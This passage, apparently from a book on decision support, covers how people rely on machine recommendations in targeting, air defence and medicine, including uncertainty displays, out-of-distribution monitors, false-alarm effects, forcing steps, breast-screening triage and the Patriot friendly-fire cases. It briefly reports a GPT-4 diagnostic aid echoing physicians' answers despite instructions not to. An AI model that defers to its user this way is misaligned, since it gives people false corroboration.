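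Launchers and lorries have separate counts because people can easily mistake "right on 58 of 100" for a 58% chance that this vehicle is a launcher. If one vehicle in ten is a launcher, the chance is only 13%. The separate counts also show at a glance that the program labels lorries as launchers nearly as often as it labels launchers correctly, and they would distinguish program A from program B.

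The panel leaves out the program's own confidence score. If it showed a score of 91% for this image beside an accuracy of 58%, the officer might rely on whichever figure suited her. Engineers could include the score if they had enough hazy test images to show how often the program is right when it scores that high. They have 100, of which only a few might score that high, so they probably don't have enough.

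The line on known failures comes from the open doubts in the assurance case and from errors that users have reported. It should name only failures that could affect the image on the screen, because officers would soon stop noticing a standing list of twenty. Naming the tanker gives the officer a specific alternative to check, which is more useful than a general warning that the program can make mistakes.

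The last line gives her something to do besides accept or reject the label. It should describe evidence about the vehicle, not just a change to the image that would alter the program's answer. Brightening the picture might change the label from "launcher" to "lorry" without showing what the vehicle is. If no further evidence can arrive in time, the line should make that clear so she doesn't wait for it.

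The panel depends on the software recognising haze. If the software classed a hazy image as clear, the officer would see "right on 882 of 900" beside a label that was little better than a guess, which would be worse than showing her nothing. When the conditions are uncertain, the panel should use the poorer record. Somebody also has to keep the panel up to date. If one person must approve every change to its list of known failures, the list could become as outdated as the target database that still showed a school as a military site.

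Reading all four lines takes about 15 seconds, which is reasonable for one vehicle but impossible for forty radar tracks. A faster display might show only "weak in haze" and keep the rest for tracks the operator selects. Any spoken report should include the same phrase for officers who never see the screen, and saying "Launcher, software only, weak in haze" takes only about three seconds.

Nobody has tested this panel, and the experiments described so far tested only parts of the idea. The West Point cadets were more willing to change their answers when told that the adviser had been extensively tested. A vague assurance like that could make the officer rely more on the program in haze as well as in clear weather.

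The panel could also make the officer too sceptical of the program, as happened when Li and colleagues warned people that an AI was overconfident. After seeing "58 of 100" several times, she might doubt the program even on clear images, where it is right 98% of the time.

This panel differs from a general label mainly in that its test record changes with the conditions of each case, and people in these experiments never saw such a record. A trial could show two groups of analysts the same clear and hazy images, giving one group the panel and the other the words "94% accurate". The panel would be worth having if the group using it followed fewer of the machine's wrong labels in haze without rejecting more correct ones in clear weather.

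## Warning when the system is outside the conditions it was tested in

A display can show the right test record only if the software notices that conditions have changed. The part that does this is a run-time monitor, which checks during use whether each input still fits the operating envelope, the conditions for which engineers designed and tested the system. For the program that tells missile launchers from lorries, it might work like this:

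1. Before deployment, engineers write down the envelope: daylight, clear air, this drone's camera, an altitude of 500 to 2,000 metres, version 4 of the software.
2. The monitor compares each new image with that description.
3. If the image fits, the label appears as usual. If it doesn't, the monitor can add a warning, withhold the label, or hand the image to an analyst to identify without help.

Showing the label with a warning preserves whatever information the label contains, but a hurried officer may follow the label anyway. Withholding the label prevents that, but some of the withheld labels will have been right. Handing the identification over to the analyst helps only if the analyst can identify the vehicle through the same haze.

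### Checking conditions directly

Some checks need no statistics. The drone's clock and position show whether it is dark, its altimeter gives the height, and the software can read its own version number. The software can also compare readings from two sensors that measure the same thing. These rules are simple and easy to explain to a crew, but they cover only the conditions somebody thought to list. Engineers who listed haze and darkness may have forgotten snow. *Towards Dependable Autonomous Systems Based on Bayesian Deep Learning Components* (2023) therefore allows for monitors that use rules, methods learned from data, or both.

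It would be simpler to watch the model's own confidence and warn when it drops. Unfortunately, it may not drop. A standard classifier divides its confidence among the labels it knows, with nothing left over for "none of these". Suppose the program separates lorries, about 8 metres long, from launchers, about 12 metres long, using the formula

P(launcher) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2 × (length − 10)))

The program classifies a 12-metre vehicle with 98% confidence. It classifies a 20-metre object with more than 99.9999% confidence, although the object is longer than anything in the training images and may be a railway wagon. Confidence rises with distance from the boundary between the two known types, even when the object is also less like every example the program learned from. Real networks use many more features, but they can go wrong in the same way.

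In *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021), Park, Awadalla and colleagues gave photographs of faces to a program that sorts skin lesions into seven types. The program classified every face as a vascular lesion.

### Measuring how unfamiliar an input is

Statistical detectors compare a new input with the training data as a whole. One common measure, the Mahalanobis distance, counts how many standard deviations an input lies from the average, allowing for features that normally rise and fall together. For two features with a correlation of ρ, whose distances from their averages are z₁ and z₂ standard deviations, it is

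distance² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

Airliners tend to fly fast when high and slowly when low. Suppose speed and height have a correlation of 0.8. An aircraft 1.5 standard deviations above average on both has a distance of 1.6, which is unremarkable. One that is equally fast but 1.5 standard deviations below average in height has a distance of 4.7. A rule that checked speed and height separately would pass both aircraft, but the detector would flag the second.

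Park and colleagues applied this measure to the internal features of three medical programs, alongside a second method based on correlations between features. They set each detector to flag 5% of normal inputs.

| Unfamiliar input | Program's accuracy on normal inputs | Accuracy on unfamiliar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, given to the skin program | 92% | No right answer exists | 95–100% |
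| Skin images from another collection | 92% | 74% | 10–26% |
| Lung sounds from another stethoscope | 79% | 2% | 42–46% |
| Healthy people imitating Parkinson's tremor | 82% | 27% | 98–99% |

The detectors caught nearly all the faces, which a nurse would have noticed without them. They missed more than half of the stethoscope recordings, on which the program was almost always wrong. A third detector, used without retraining the program, flagged none of the faces. So a crew can't assume an input is normal just because there is no warning, and engineers need to test a monitor on subtle changes as well as obvious ones.

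### An error estimate for each situation

An "uncertainty wrapper" is a separate program, built around a model, that estimates how likely the model's current answer is to be wrong. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) describes its two parts. A scope model estimates whether the input belongs to the intended use. A quality model uses a decision tree to group inputs by conditions such as haze or darkness, then looks up the error rate for the current input's group. Engineers measure these rates on representative data not used to build the tree, and report an upper limit at a chosen confidence level instead of the average.

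On the launcher program's test results, the 95% upper limits on the error rate would be about 3% for clear images and 51% for hazy ones. For hazy images at dusk, with seven errors in 12 tests, the limit would be 82%. The wrapper automatically sets the limit further above the observed error rate when there are fewer tests. If the scope model also gave a clear image a 10% chance of being outside the intended use, a cautious designer could count all images outside the intended use as errors, which would raise the limit for that image from 3% to about 13%.

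The estimate can jump from 3% to 51% when a very slight increase in haze moves an image across a boundary in the tree. The 2022 study tries to reduce these jumps. Using several images can also help. Groß (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, made a program's answers more accurate by combining them over successive pictures of a traffic sign, and improved the error estimates by using information about the sequence. But successive pictures share the same haze, so ten matching answers from them are much weaker evidence than ten from pictures taken on different days.

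### Why most warnings will be false

Suppose 5 in 1,000 inputs fall outside the tested conditions, and the monitor flags 90% of those but also 5% of normal inputs. Out of 10,000 inputs, it would correctly flag 45 of the 50 outside those conditions and wrongly flag about 498 of the 9,950 normal ones. Only about 8% of its 543 warnings would be correct.

For half the warnings to be correct, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.45% while still catching 90% of the unfamiliar inputs. Raising the warning threshold alone would reduce false alarms, but the system would miss more of those inputs.

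A correct warning means only that the test results may not apply to the label, which may still be right. Suppose the program is right on 98% of normal inputs and 60% of those outside the tested conditions. About 5% of the flagged labels are then wrong, compared with 2% of the rest. An officer who rejected every flagged label would discard about 515 correct labels to avoid 28 wrong ones, and would still receive 191 wrong labels that had not been flagged.

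The same monitor is far more useful after a unit moves to a theatre where 30% of inputs lie outside the envelope, because about 89% of its warnings are then true. Warnings also rise from about 5 to 31 per 100 inputs, which a commander could notice within a shift. A running count may therefore be more useful than any single warning, and it doesn't interrupt anyone.

### Learning to ignore alarms

Designers usually set alarm thresholds low because they fear missing a real danger. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, the usual result is that most alarms are false and operators respond more slowly or less often. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) reports that false alarms make people less willing to act when an alarm sounds, while missed dangers make them less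 willing to rely on the system when it is silent.

*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of devices that nurses use to watch patients, covers 48 studies of alerts, 30 of which reported mainly negative effects. Staff ignored alarms, including some that could have signalled that a patient was getting worse, and sometimes switched them off.

False alarms don't always make air traffic controllers less responsive to true ones. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar data around 497 alerts at five American facilities. Although 47% of the alerts were false, controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower or less likely to respond to true ones. They had often acted before the alert sounded. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer,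 Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) found that most alerts received no response, and such early action may explain some of this apparent neglect.

False alerts can still burden people who handle them well. For *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness*, Diack, Blundell and Li (2024) surveyed 26 controllers. Nineteen said false alerts increased their workload, and ten said they were less aware of the traffic.

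The controllers could see the aircraft on their screens and judge the danger. An officer who is told "this image is unlike the training data" usually can't judge the danger herself, because she has never seen the training data. The hospital results are probably the better guide to her situation. Naming the reason for the warning where possible would help, since she can check for "haze" by looking at the picture.

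Graded warnings are another way to cope with false alarms. Suppose a strong warning requires an input to be much further from the training data than a weak warning does. If 60% of the unfamiliar inputs and 0.2% of the normal ones are that far away, the monitor would give 50 strong warnings, 30 of them true, and 493 weak ones, 15 of them true. The strong warnings would justify interrupting the officer, while the weak ones could go into the running count.

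Experiments only partly support graded warnings. Extra warning levels often help people ignore false alarms without helping them catch more real problems. In the 2007 cockpit experiments, three levels of traffic alert were no better than two.

### Tests with people

Few experiments have tested warnings about unfamiliar inputs. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) described research on how people work with AI on such inputs as rare. It cited a finding by Chiang and Yin that people relied on the AI more when the inputs were unfamiliar, even though the AI performed worse on them.

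*Warnings and Endorsements* reports the most encouraging result, from online experiments in which participants adjusted an AI's predictions. Participants who saw a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar cases adjusted both by similar amounts, and their final predictions were 143% to 176% further from the best prediction than those of people who saw only one kind. Warning them about unfamiliar cases reduced this distance by 35%, telling them when a case was familiar (an endorsement) reduced it by 28%, and doing both reduced it by 49%.

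Each message depended directly on whether a case's values were outliers, so participants presumably saw few false warnings, whereas 92% of the warnings shown to the officer in the earlier example would be false. A weak detector could also make endorsements dangerous. Park's detectors would have endorsed more than half of the stethoscope recordings that the lung program almost always got wrong.

Park and colleagues ran a test with 192 online participants. They turned the detector's output into a "confidence score" from 0 to 100, and people trusted results with high scores more and those with low scores less. However, the cases were hypothetical and the score was misleading. It gave at least 90 to most familiar inputs, including lung sounds, but the lung program was right on only 79% of those sounds. The score measures familiarity rather than accuracy, so it needs a different name. None of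 these experiments used military operators, so nobody knows how a trained crew would respond after a month of mostly false warnings.

### The Boeing 737 MAX alert

A monitor can also be out of action without anyone telling the crew. The Boeing 737 MAX had two sensors for angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. An "AOA Disagree" message was supposed to appear when their readings differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* (2020), the message could not appear on over 80% of the aircraft.

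The alert was standard equipment, but the software linked it to an optional display that most airlines didn't buy. Boeing told its supplier, Collins, in 2014 not to link the two. In 2015, Collins restored the link while fixing a different fault, and Boeing tested and accepted the change without noticing. Boeing discovered the problem in August 2017, three months after airlines began flying the aircraft, and decided to postpone the repair until 2020. It told neither the airlines nor the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and its manuals continued to describe a working alert.

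On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. An Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed the following March. Both crashes involved false angle-of-attack data, which could cause software called MCAS to push the nose down, and neither aircraft had a working alert.

The alert would have shown the crew that at least one sensor was probably wrong. It would not have shown them which one, that MCAS was using the faulty reading, or what to do. Boeing had removed MCAS from the crew manual, so pilots who saw the alert would have been unlikely to connect it with the aircraft's movements. Boeing said the alert had "never been designed to prompt any specific action by the crew", and both Boeing and the FAA concluded that its absence was not a safety issue.

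That may be right about the last few minutes of the flight, but the alert could have mattered earlier. The Lion Air aircraft had shown the same sensor fault on its previous flight. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) from KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, found that the missing alert made it harder for an engineer to identify the fault before the aircraft flew again. A monitor's warnings should therefore reach the people who maintain a system as well as those who use it. The display should also show when the monitor is off, because pilots who believed the manual would have taken the absence of an alert to mean that the sensors agreed.

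### When test results go out of date

*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) warns that a change to a learned component, such as a software update, can invalidate an assurance case that reviewers have already accepted. The change can also make the monitor unreliable, because a detector that measures distance using the model's internal features needs new measurements when those features change. Comparing version numbers would catch out-of-date measurements with almost no effort.

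A new theatre is harder to detect, and an enemy may be trying to prevent detection. Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*, imagine a program that has learned to tell enemy vehicles apart partly by their camouflage. If the enemy introduces a new pattern, the image is unfamiliar and the program can report high uncertainty. If the enemy paints one type of vehicle in another type's usual pattern, the image contains only familiar features and the program may be wrong without warning. An explanation showing that the program relied on camouflage would then help an analyst who knew that the enemy swapped patterns between vehicles. The example is hypothetical, but it shows why a monitor for unfamiliar inputs is a poor defence against an enemy who can imitate familiar ones.

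A dynamic assurance case is a safety argument meant to stay up to date while the system is in use. Engineers link some of its claims to measurements made during use, and software raises or lowers confidence in those claims as the measurements arrive. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) applies this approach to a simulation of a driving aid that detects construction cones. Confidence rose gradually while the system met its safety targets and fell promptly when it violated one.

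They chose this rule over an exact Bayesian update because they wanted a quick response. Suppose a program was right in 980 of 1,000 tests, then gets ten of its first 20 cases wrong in a new theatre. Its accuracy over all the cases is 97%, which hides the fall to 50% in the last 20. The drawback of relying on recent cases is that a few errors may be bad luck. A program that is still right 98% of the time will make at least two errors in about 6% of 20-case runs, so a rule that cut confidence after two errors would sometimes do so when accuracy had not fallen.

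Some systems can produce new evidence as well as track old claims. In *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017), software for an underwater vehicle selects a new configuration, verifies that it meets three requirements, and adds the result to the assurance case. This works because the software can calculate whether a configuration meets the requirements, which it could not do for a question such as whether a vehicle in a photograph is a launcher.

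A targeting unit may wait weeks to learn whether a label was right, or never find out. Its assurance case would have to rely on indirect signs, such as the rate of monitor warnings or how often analysts overrule the program. These can change for other reasons, such as analysts becoming complacent. *ACCESS* (2024), a method for building such cases, specifies that the evaluation should report whether the case is still valid without taking control of the system. A unit using decision support would therefore need to decide in advance who receives that report and who has the authority to switch the recommendations off.

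## When the recommendation appears and what the person must do first

Changing when a program's recommendations appear is a less drastic way to stop people following its mistakes than switching them off. An operator who sees the program's red "hostile" symbol first may never form an answer of her own. If she has already written down "airliner", she must compare her answer with the program's.

For a radar track, the main possibilities are:

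| Sequence | Is the operator's first look independent? | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The label appears before the radar data | No | She anchors on the label |
| Label and data appear together | Only if she ignores the label | The same, perhaps more weakly |
| She records an identification, then sees the label | Yes | She clings to her own answer |
| The label appears when she asks for it | Yes, if she thinks before asking | She asks every time, or never |
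| The label appears only when the program is likely to help | Only where there is no label | She takes silence to mean "harmless" |
| She and the program report separately to the officer | Yes | The officer has to settle every disagreement |

When the operator answers before seeing the machine's label, only that first answer is independent of it. If she writes "airliner", then sees the label "hostile" and changes her answer to match, the officer should hear both of her answers. Otherwise the report will sound as if she and the machine had separately identified the aircraft as hostile.

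### Clinicians who commit themselves first

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested 19 veterinary radiologists, who each checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's results alongside the image. The other eight recorded their own findings, then saw the AI's results and could change their answers.

When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw its results from the start reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered first. With so few participants, that gap could be due to chance. Findings near the AI's threshold for flagging, a confidence of at least 60%, give better evidence of anchoring. Radiologists who saw the AI's results from the start reported 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it, compared with 25% and 40% for those who answered first.

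After committing to their own answers, the radiologists changed only 70 of 10,560, and only about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI's. They therefore avoided some of the AI's mistakes but also missed out on much of its help. Overall accuracy was 90% for the radiologists who answered first, 91% for the other group and 94% for the AI alone. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so answering first took no extra time.

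Whether radiologists saw the AI's results before or after answering made little difference for findings that needed urgent care. They reported 67% of the flagged urgent findings when they saw the results from the start and 65% when they answered first. They may have looked harder at anything that could kill the dog, and an officer deciding whether to fire might do the same. But Fogliato and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing the main results, so it needs to be tested in a separate study.

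In other studies, people changed their answers much more after committing to one. Participants in the drone experiments also answered first, yet they reversed their answers in most cases where the robot disagreed. They were recalling a picture they had barely seen, while the veterinary radiologists were doing their own job. In the pathology study *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), participants moved on average about halfway from their own estimate to the AI's, though an estimate is easier to adjust slightly than a yes-or-no answer. Those participants also seemed to give the AI more weight when short of time, so an operator under time pressure may not keep to her first answer as firmly as the radiologists did.

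### Steps that force some thought

Doctors and pilots use checklists and deliberate pauses to interrupt a quick judgement before they act on it. Psychologists call such steps cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them on 199 online participants, who looked at photographs of meals. Participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrate. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient for 75% of the meals. The experiment had six conditions:

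- no AI
- the AI's suggestion and an explanation, shown at once
- the same, with a confidence figure when the AI was uncertain
- the suggestion and explanation only on request
- the suggestion and explanation after the participant had answered, with a chance to change the answer
- the suggestion and explanation after a 30-second wait

The last three are the forcing steps. The table combines them and compares them with the two conditions that showed the advice at once.

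| | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the AI's ingredient when the AI was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing steps cut over-reliance by a quarter, but people who received wrong advice still did much worse than people who received none. The effect was weaker for the whole decision, which included choosing the replacement. People followed wrong advice on the whole decision 30% of the time without a forcing step and 26% with one, a difference that could be due to chance. Results for the three forcing steps did not differ significantly. A simple wait may work as well as writing down an answer, or the experiment may have been too small to tell.

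Forcing steps helped on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong but hardly changed overall accuracy, so they probably did some harm on the rest. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time with immediate advice and 67% with a forcing step. On those figures, forcing steps raise accuracy only if the AI is wrong in more than about a fifth of cases. With a more accurate AI, they would be worth using only where following a wrong recommendation does more harm than rejecting a right one. That could easily be the case when firing a missile, but it is less clear when sorting a week of drone footage.

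Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. Their evidence is mainly correlations between ratings and performance. When asked whether they would like to use the system often, people gave the forcing designs an average of 3.62 out of 5 and the designs that showed the recommendation immediately 3.78, but the difference was not significant. They rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 compared with 2.64.

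The benefits were larger for people who scored high on "need for cognition", a measure of how much a person enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing steps raised the share of completely correct decisions from 2% to 11% among high scorers. Among low scorers, the rise from 3% to 6% could be due to chance. A unit therefore can't assume that a forcing step will help the operators who most need it.

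### Advice from language models

Unlike the radar program, a language model may read the person's answer before giving its own, which creates a new problem. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American physicians written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up for joint diagnosis. Some physicians saw its analysis first. The others wrote their own answers, pasted them into the system with the case, and then revised them.

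Physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first and 82% when they gave their own answers first, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 87%. The physicians who answered first had scored 75% before they saw the AI's analysis, so they were much more willing to change their minds than the veterinary radiologists. Some of their gain may have come from a second look at the case, since the study had no comparison group that revised its answers without AI.

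Physicians did about nine points better on the final diagnosis and next steps when the AI went first, possibly because the AI copied physicians who went first. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first and 3% when the AI did. The 3% is surprisingly low, because physicians in that group had read the AI's list before writing their own. The researchers also chose this comparison after the trial. Still, the AI sometimes followed the physician's answer despite instructions to disregard it.

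If an analyst tells a chatbot that she thinks a ship is carrying weapons components, its agreement may be no evidence that she is right. It is safer to have the chatbot record its answer before it receives hers, and then to show the two together.

Ordinary access to GPT-4 barely helped physicians in the earlier trial, which used the same cases. Everett and colleagues credit the improvement to their design, which is plausible, but their physicians also had more experience with AI. Only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

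### Advice only some of the time

Software can also withhold advice that is unlikely to help. If the track-labelling program in the earlier example showed only its high-confidence labels, the operator would see a wrong label on fewer than 1% of all tracks instead of 10%. But she would have to identify the rest unaided, so withholding the other labels helps only if she is better than the program at identifying those tracks.

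Withholding some advice may also change how people treat the advice they get. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) asked 455 people to make eight financial decisions. Participants answered first, then saw AI-written advice and could change their answer. For one group, the AI twice displayed "No advice available." The researchers then measured how often people switched to the AI's choice on the last two decisions, where everyone received advice.

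Among people who rated their own financial skill highest, selective advice raised acceptance from 38.2% to 53.3%. Among the others, acceptance fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that confident people find it tiring to keep reconciling advice with their own judgement, and that occasionally getting no advice gives them a rest.

The experiment can't show whether selective advice reduces over-reliance, because all the advice was sound. If a program is sometimes wrong, confident operators might accept more of its mistakes too. The researchers also withheld advice at random, although they had told participants that the AI would advise when its input was judged useful. Where the selective group received no advice, the other group was twice advised to pick a particular good option, even if they had already picked an equally good one. Part of the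 effect may therefore come from sparing people pointless advice.

### The Swedish breast-screening trial

Software can also decide how many people look at a case. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to screening with AI or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every scan without AI. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe how the AI was used:

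1. It gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, which the radiologists could see from the start.
2. Scans with a score of 10, about a tenth of the total, went to two radiologists. The rest went to one.
3. On scans scoring 8 or more, the AI also marked suspicious areas. These marks stayed hidden until the radiologist turned them on, which the instructions said to do at the end of the reading.
4. The instructions also told radiologists to call back women whose scans were in the riskiest 1%, unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

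| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. The last row comes from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Interval cancers are those that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Their rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to accept a rate up to 20% higher, so the AI method passed, but the trial did not show that it prevents interval cancers.

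The rates amount to about 11 fewer interval cancers, while screening found 76 more cancers. Some of the other 65 would probably have turned up at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Gommers and colleagues also report that screening found 80.5% of all known cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Every extra cancer found raises that percentage, including any that would never have harmed the woman.

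The trial is hard to interpret as evidence on the order of advice. Screening in the AI group combined visible scores, triage to one or two readers, marks and the instruction on call-backs, while screening in the other group used none of these. Radiologists may have found the extra cancers because of the marks, because the scores showed them where to look harder, or because of the instruction. To separate the effects of triage and marks, researchers would need four groups: neither, triage alone, marks alone and both. MASAI needed about 100,000 women for two groups, so a four-group trial would be very expensive.

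In the trial, radiologists read each scan before turning on the AI's marks, but they already knew the scan's AI score, so this was not a pure person-first sequence either. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists in another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, read each scan without seeing the AI's result. Any scan above a set AI score went to a consensus conference, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This keeps the radiologists' readings independent of the AI but does not reduce the number of readings they do.

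An air defence unit could copy the MASAI breast-screening trial by sending only high-scoring tracks to a second operator. But an enemy, unlike a tumour, can deliberately seek a low score. One who learned to fly like an airliner would avoid both the hostile label and the second operator.

### One option, a ranked list or several plans

The options in a list may all rest on the same mistake, even though a list seems to leave more of the decision to the person. The AI in the meal experiment offered four replacement ingredients, ranked by carbohydrate and flavour. When it had failed to recognise the right ingredient, all four replaced the wrong one.

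The same could happen with a recommended response to a radar track. Suppose the program identifies 90% of tracks correctly and lists three possible responses for each. Among the other 10%, it may mistake an airliner for a hostile aircraft and list three ways to shoot it down, in which case ranking the options would not help.

Distinct plans would start from different assumptions. The display might offer "engage, if this is a fighter", "call on the emergency frequency, if this is an airliner with a failed transponder" and "wait 20 seconds for the second radar". The officer could then see which fact her decision depends on. Reading three plans of 30 words each would take her about 22 of her 90 seconds. A rule requiring three plans is also easy to satisfy with one serious plan and two that nobody would choose.

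Everett and colleagues' system gave physicians five ranked diagnoses and seven next steps, more than the three of each they needed, to broaden their thinking. The trial did not compare this with a shorter list, so it can't show whether the extra options helped. In the image-labelling experiment described earlier, ten ranked answers beat a single answer on one set of hard images and did worse on another. None of these experiments compared one plan with several based on different assumptions, so the case for offering distinct plans still rests on argument alone.

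### The cost of friction

The main objection to forcing steps is that they take time. If an operator needs ten seconds to record an identification, forty tracks will take her nearly seven minutes. If the pathology result holds for her, any step that takes time could also make her rely more on the program afterwards.

Forcing steps can also become routine. An operator who must type an answer before she can see the label may learn to type "hostile" every time. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which forcing steps made automation bias worse, and mentions alert fatigue among physicians. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can add to people's mental load and make them perform worse. The meal experiment lasted about 15 minutes, so it doesn't show how people would respond to forcing steps after many shifts.

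The usual reply is to reserve forcing steps for cases that are doubtful or have high stakes. Stakes are the safer criterion, because the program usually has to identify the doubtful cases, and it will miss those where it assigns high confidence to a wrong answer. A unit could require the operator to record an identification before any recommendation to fire appears, but not require this for routine tracks.

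However, if the display asks for an identification only when the program has labelled a track hostile, the request reveals the label. The operator is then like a radiologist who has seen the risk score. To avoid this, the display would have to ask about some unflagged tracks too. In the earlier example with 680 flags among 10,000 tracks, adding one unflagged track for each flagged one would raise the work from about two hours to nearly four. A unit with a spare operator could instead have that operator identify the tracks separately on a screen without labels, as the radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD did. In either case, the unit must decide what the system does if the operator is still examining a track when time runs out.

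## Approval, veto and the time left to decide

A missile battery that works by approval fires on a tracked target only after a person authorises the shot, while one that works by veto fires unless a person stops it. Both give the same results if the operator always answers in time. If time runs out without an answer, the battery either holds fire or launches, depending on which system its designers chose.

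| Situation | Approval | Veto |
|---|---|---|
| The operator answers in time | Her answer decides | Her answer decides |
| She is distracted, or still checking when time runs out | The system holds fire | The system fires |
| She loses the link to the weapon | The weapon can't fire | She can't stop the weapon |

Suppose the operator runs out of time on one in ten of the 680 flags in the earlier example. Of those 68 tracks, about 19 are hostile and 49 harmless. Under approval, the battery holds fire and the 19 hostile aircraft get through. Under veto, it fires at all 68, including the 49 harmless ones. If a wrong strike is 20 times as bad as a miss, her silence leads to 19 units of harm under approval and 980 under veto. For a ship under missile attack, where a miss may be 20 times as bad as a wrong shot, the figures are 380 and 49. Because the default takes effect only when the operator doesn't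 respond, designers should choose it as if she were absent.

An enemy can also cause the operator's silence deliberately, by jamming the link. A drone that needs approval then can't fire, but the operator can no longer stop one that fires unless vetoed. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that AI-guided drones in Ukraine can increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts off their operators. Designers can add a separate rule for a lost link, such as returning to base, but the operator needs to know which rule applies. Any countdown on the operator's screen should also show what happens when it ends, such as "fires in 12 seconds unless stopped" or "expires in 12 seconds unless approved".

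### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The American Patriot air defence system can operate by approval or by veto. In semi-automatic mode it waits for an operator to authorise each engagement, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist with decades of experience of Patriot, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely. Hawley writes that the Army's original guidance was not to use automatic mode. Crews used it in 1991 against Iraqi Scud missiles, which left too little time for a person to manage each step, and the Army came to rely on it.

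On March 22, 2003, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars) coming straight at the battery. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage.

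Many of the causes dated from before that minute. The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, instead of the ones Iraq was known to have, and were so broad that the Tornado's descent met them. The aircraft's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure, which its crew didn't know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and saw little of the wider air picture. (The Ministry calls this "autonomous" operation, which here means cut off from headquarters, not automatic firing.)

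The Army had also trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. If this crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within their rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

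It's unclear whether the crew approved the shot or merely failed to stop it. The Ministry writes that the crew launched the missile, which sounds like approval, but Hawley blames both of that year's shootings on the Army's trust in automatic operation. The distinction may have mattered little, because a crew that believes the label will neither withhold approval nor use a veto.

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. In April, radar interference produced a false missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only that crews prepare. The first available launcher fired automatically and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. Hawley thinks the officer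 either didn't know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure.

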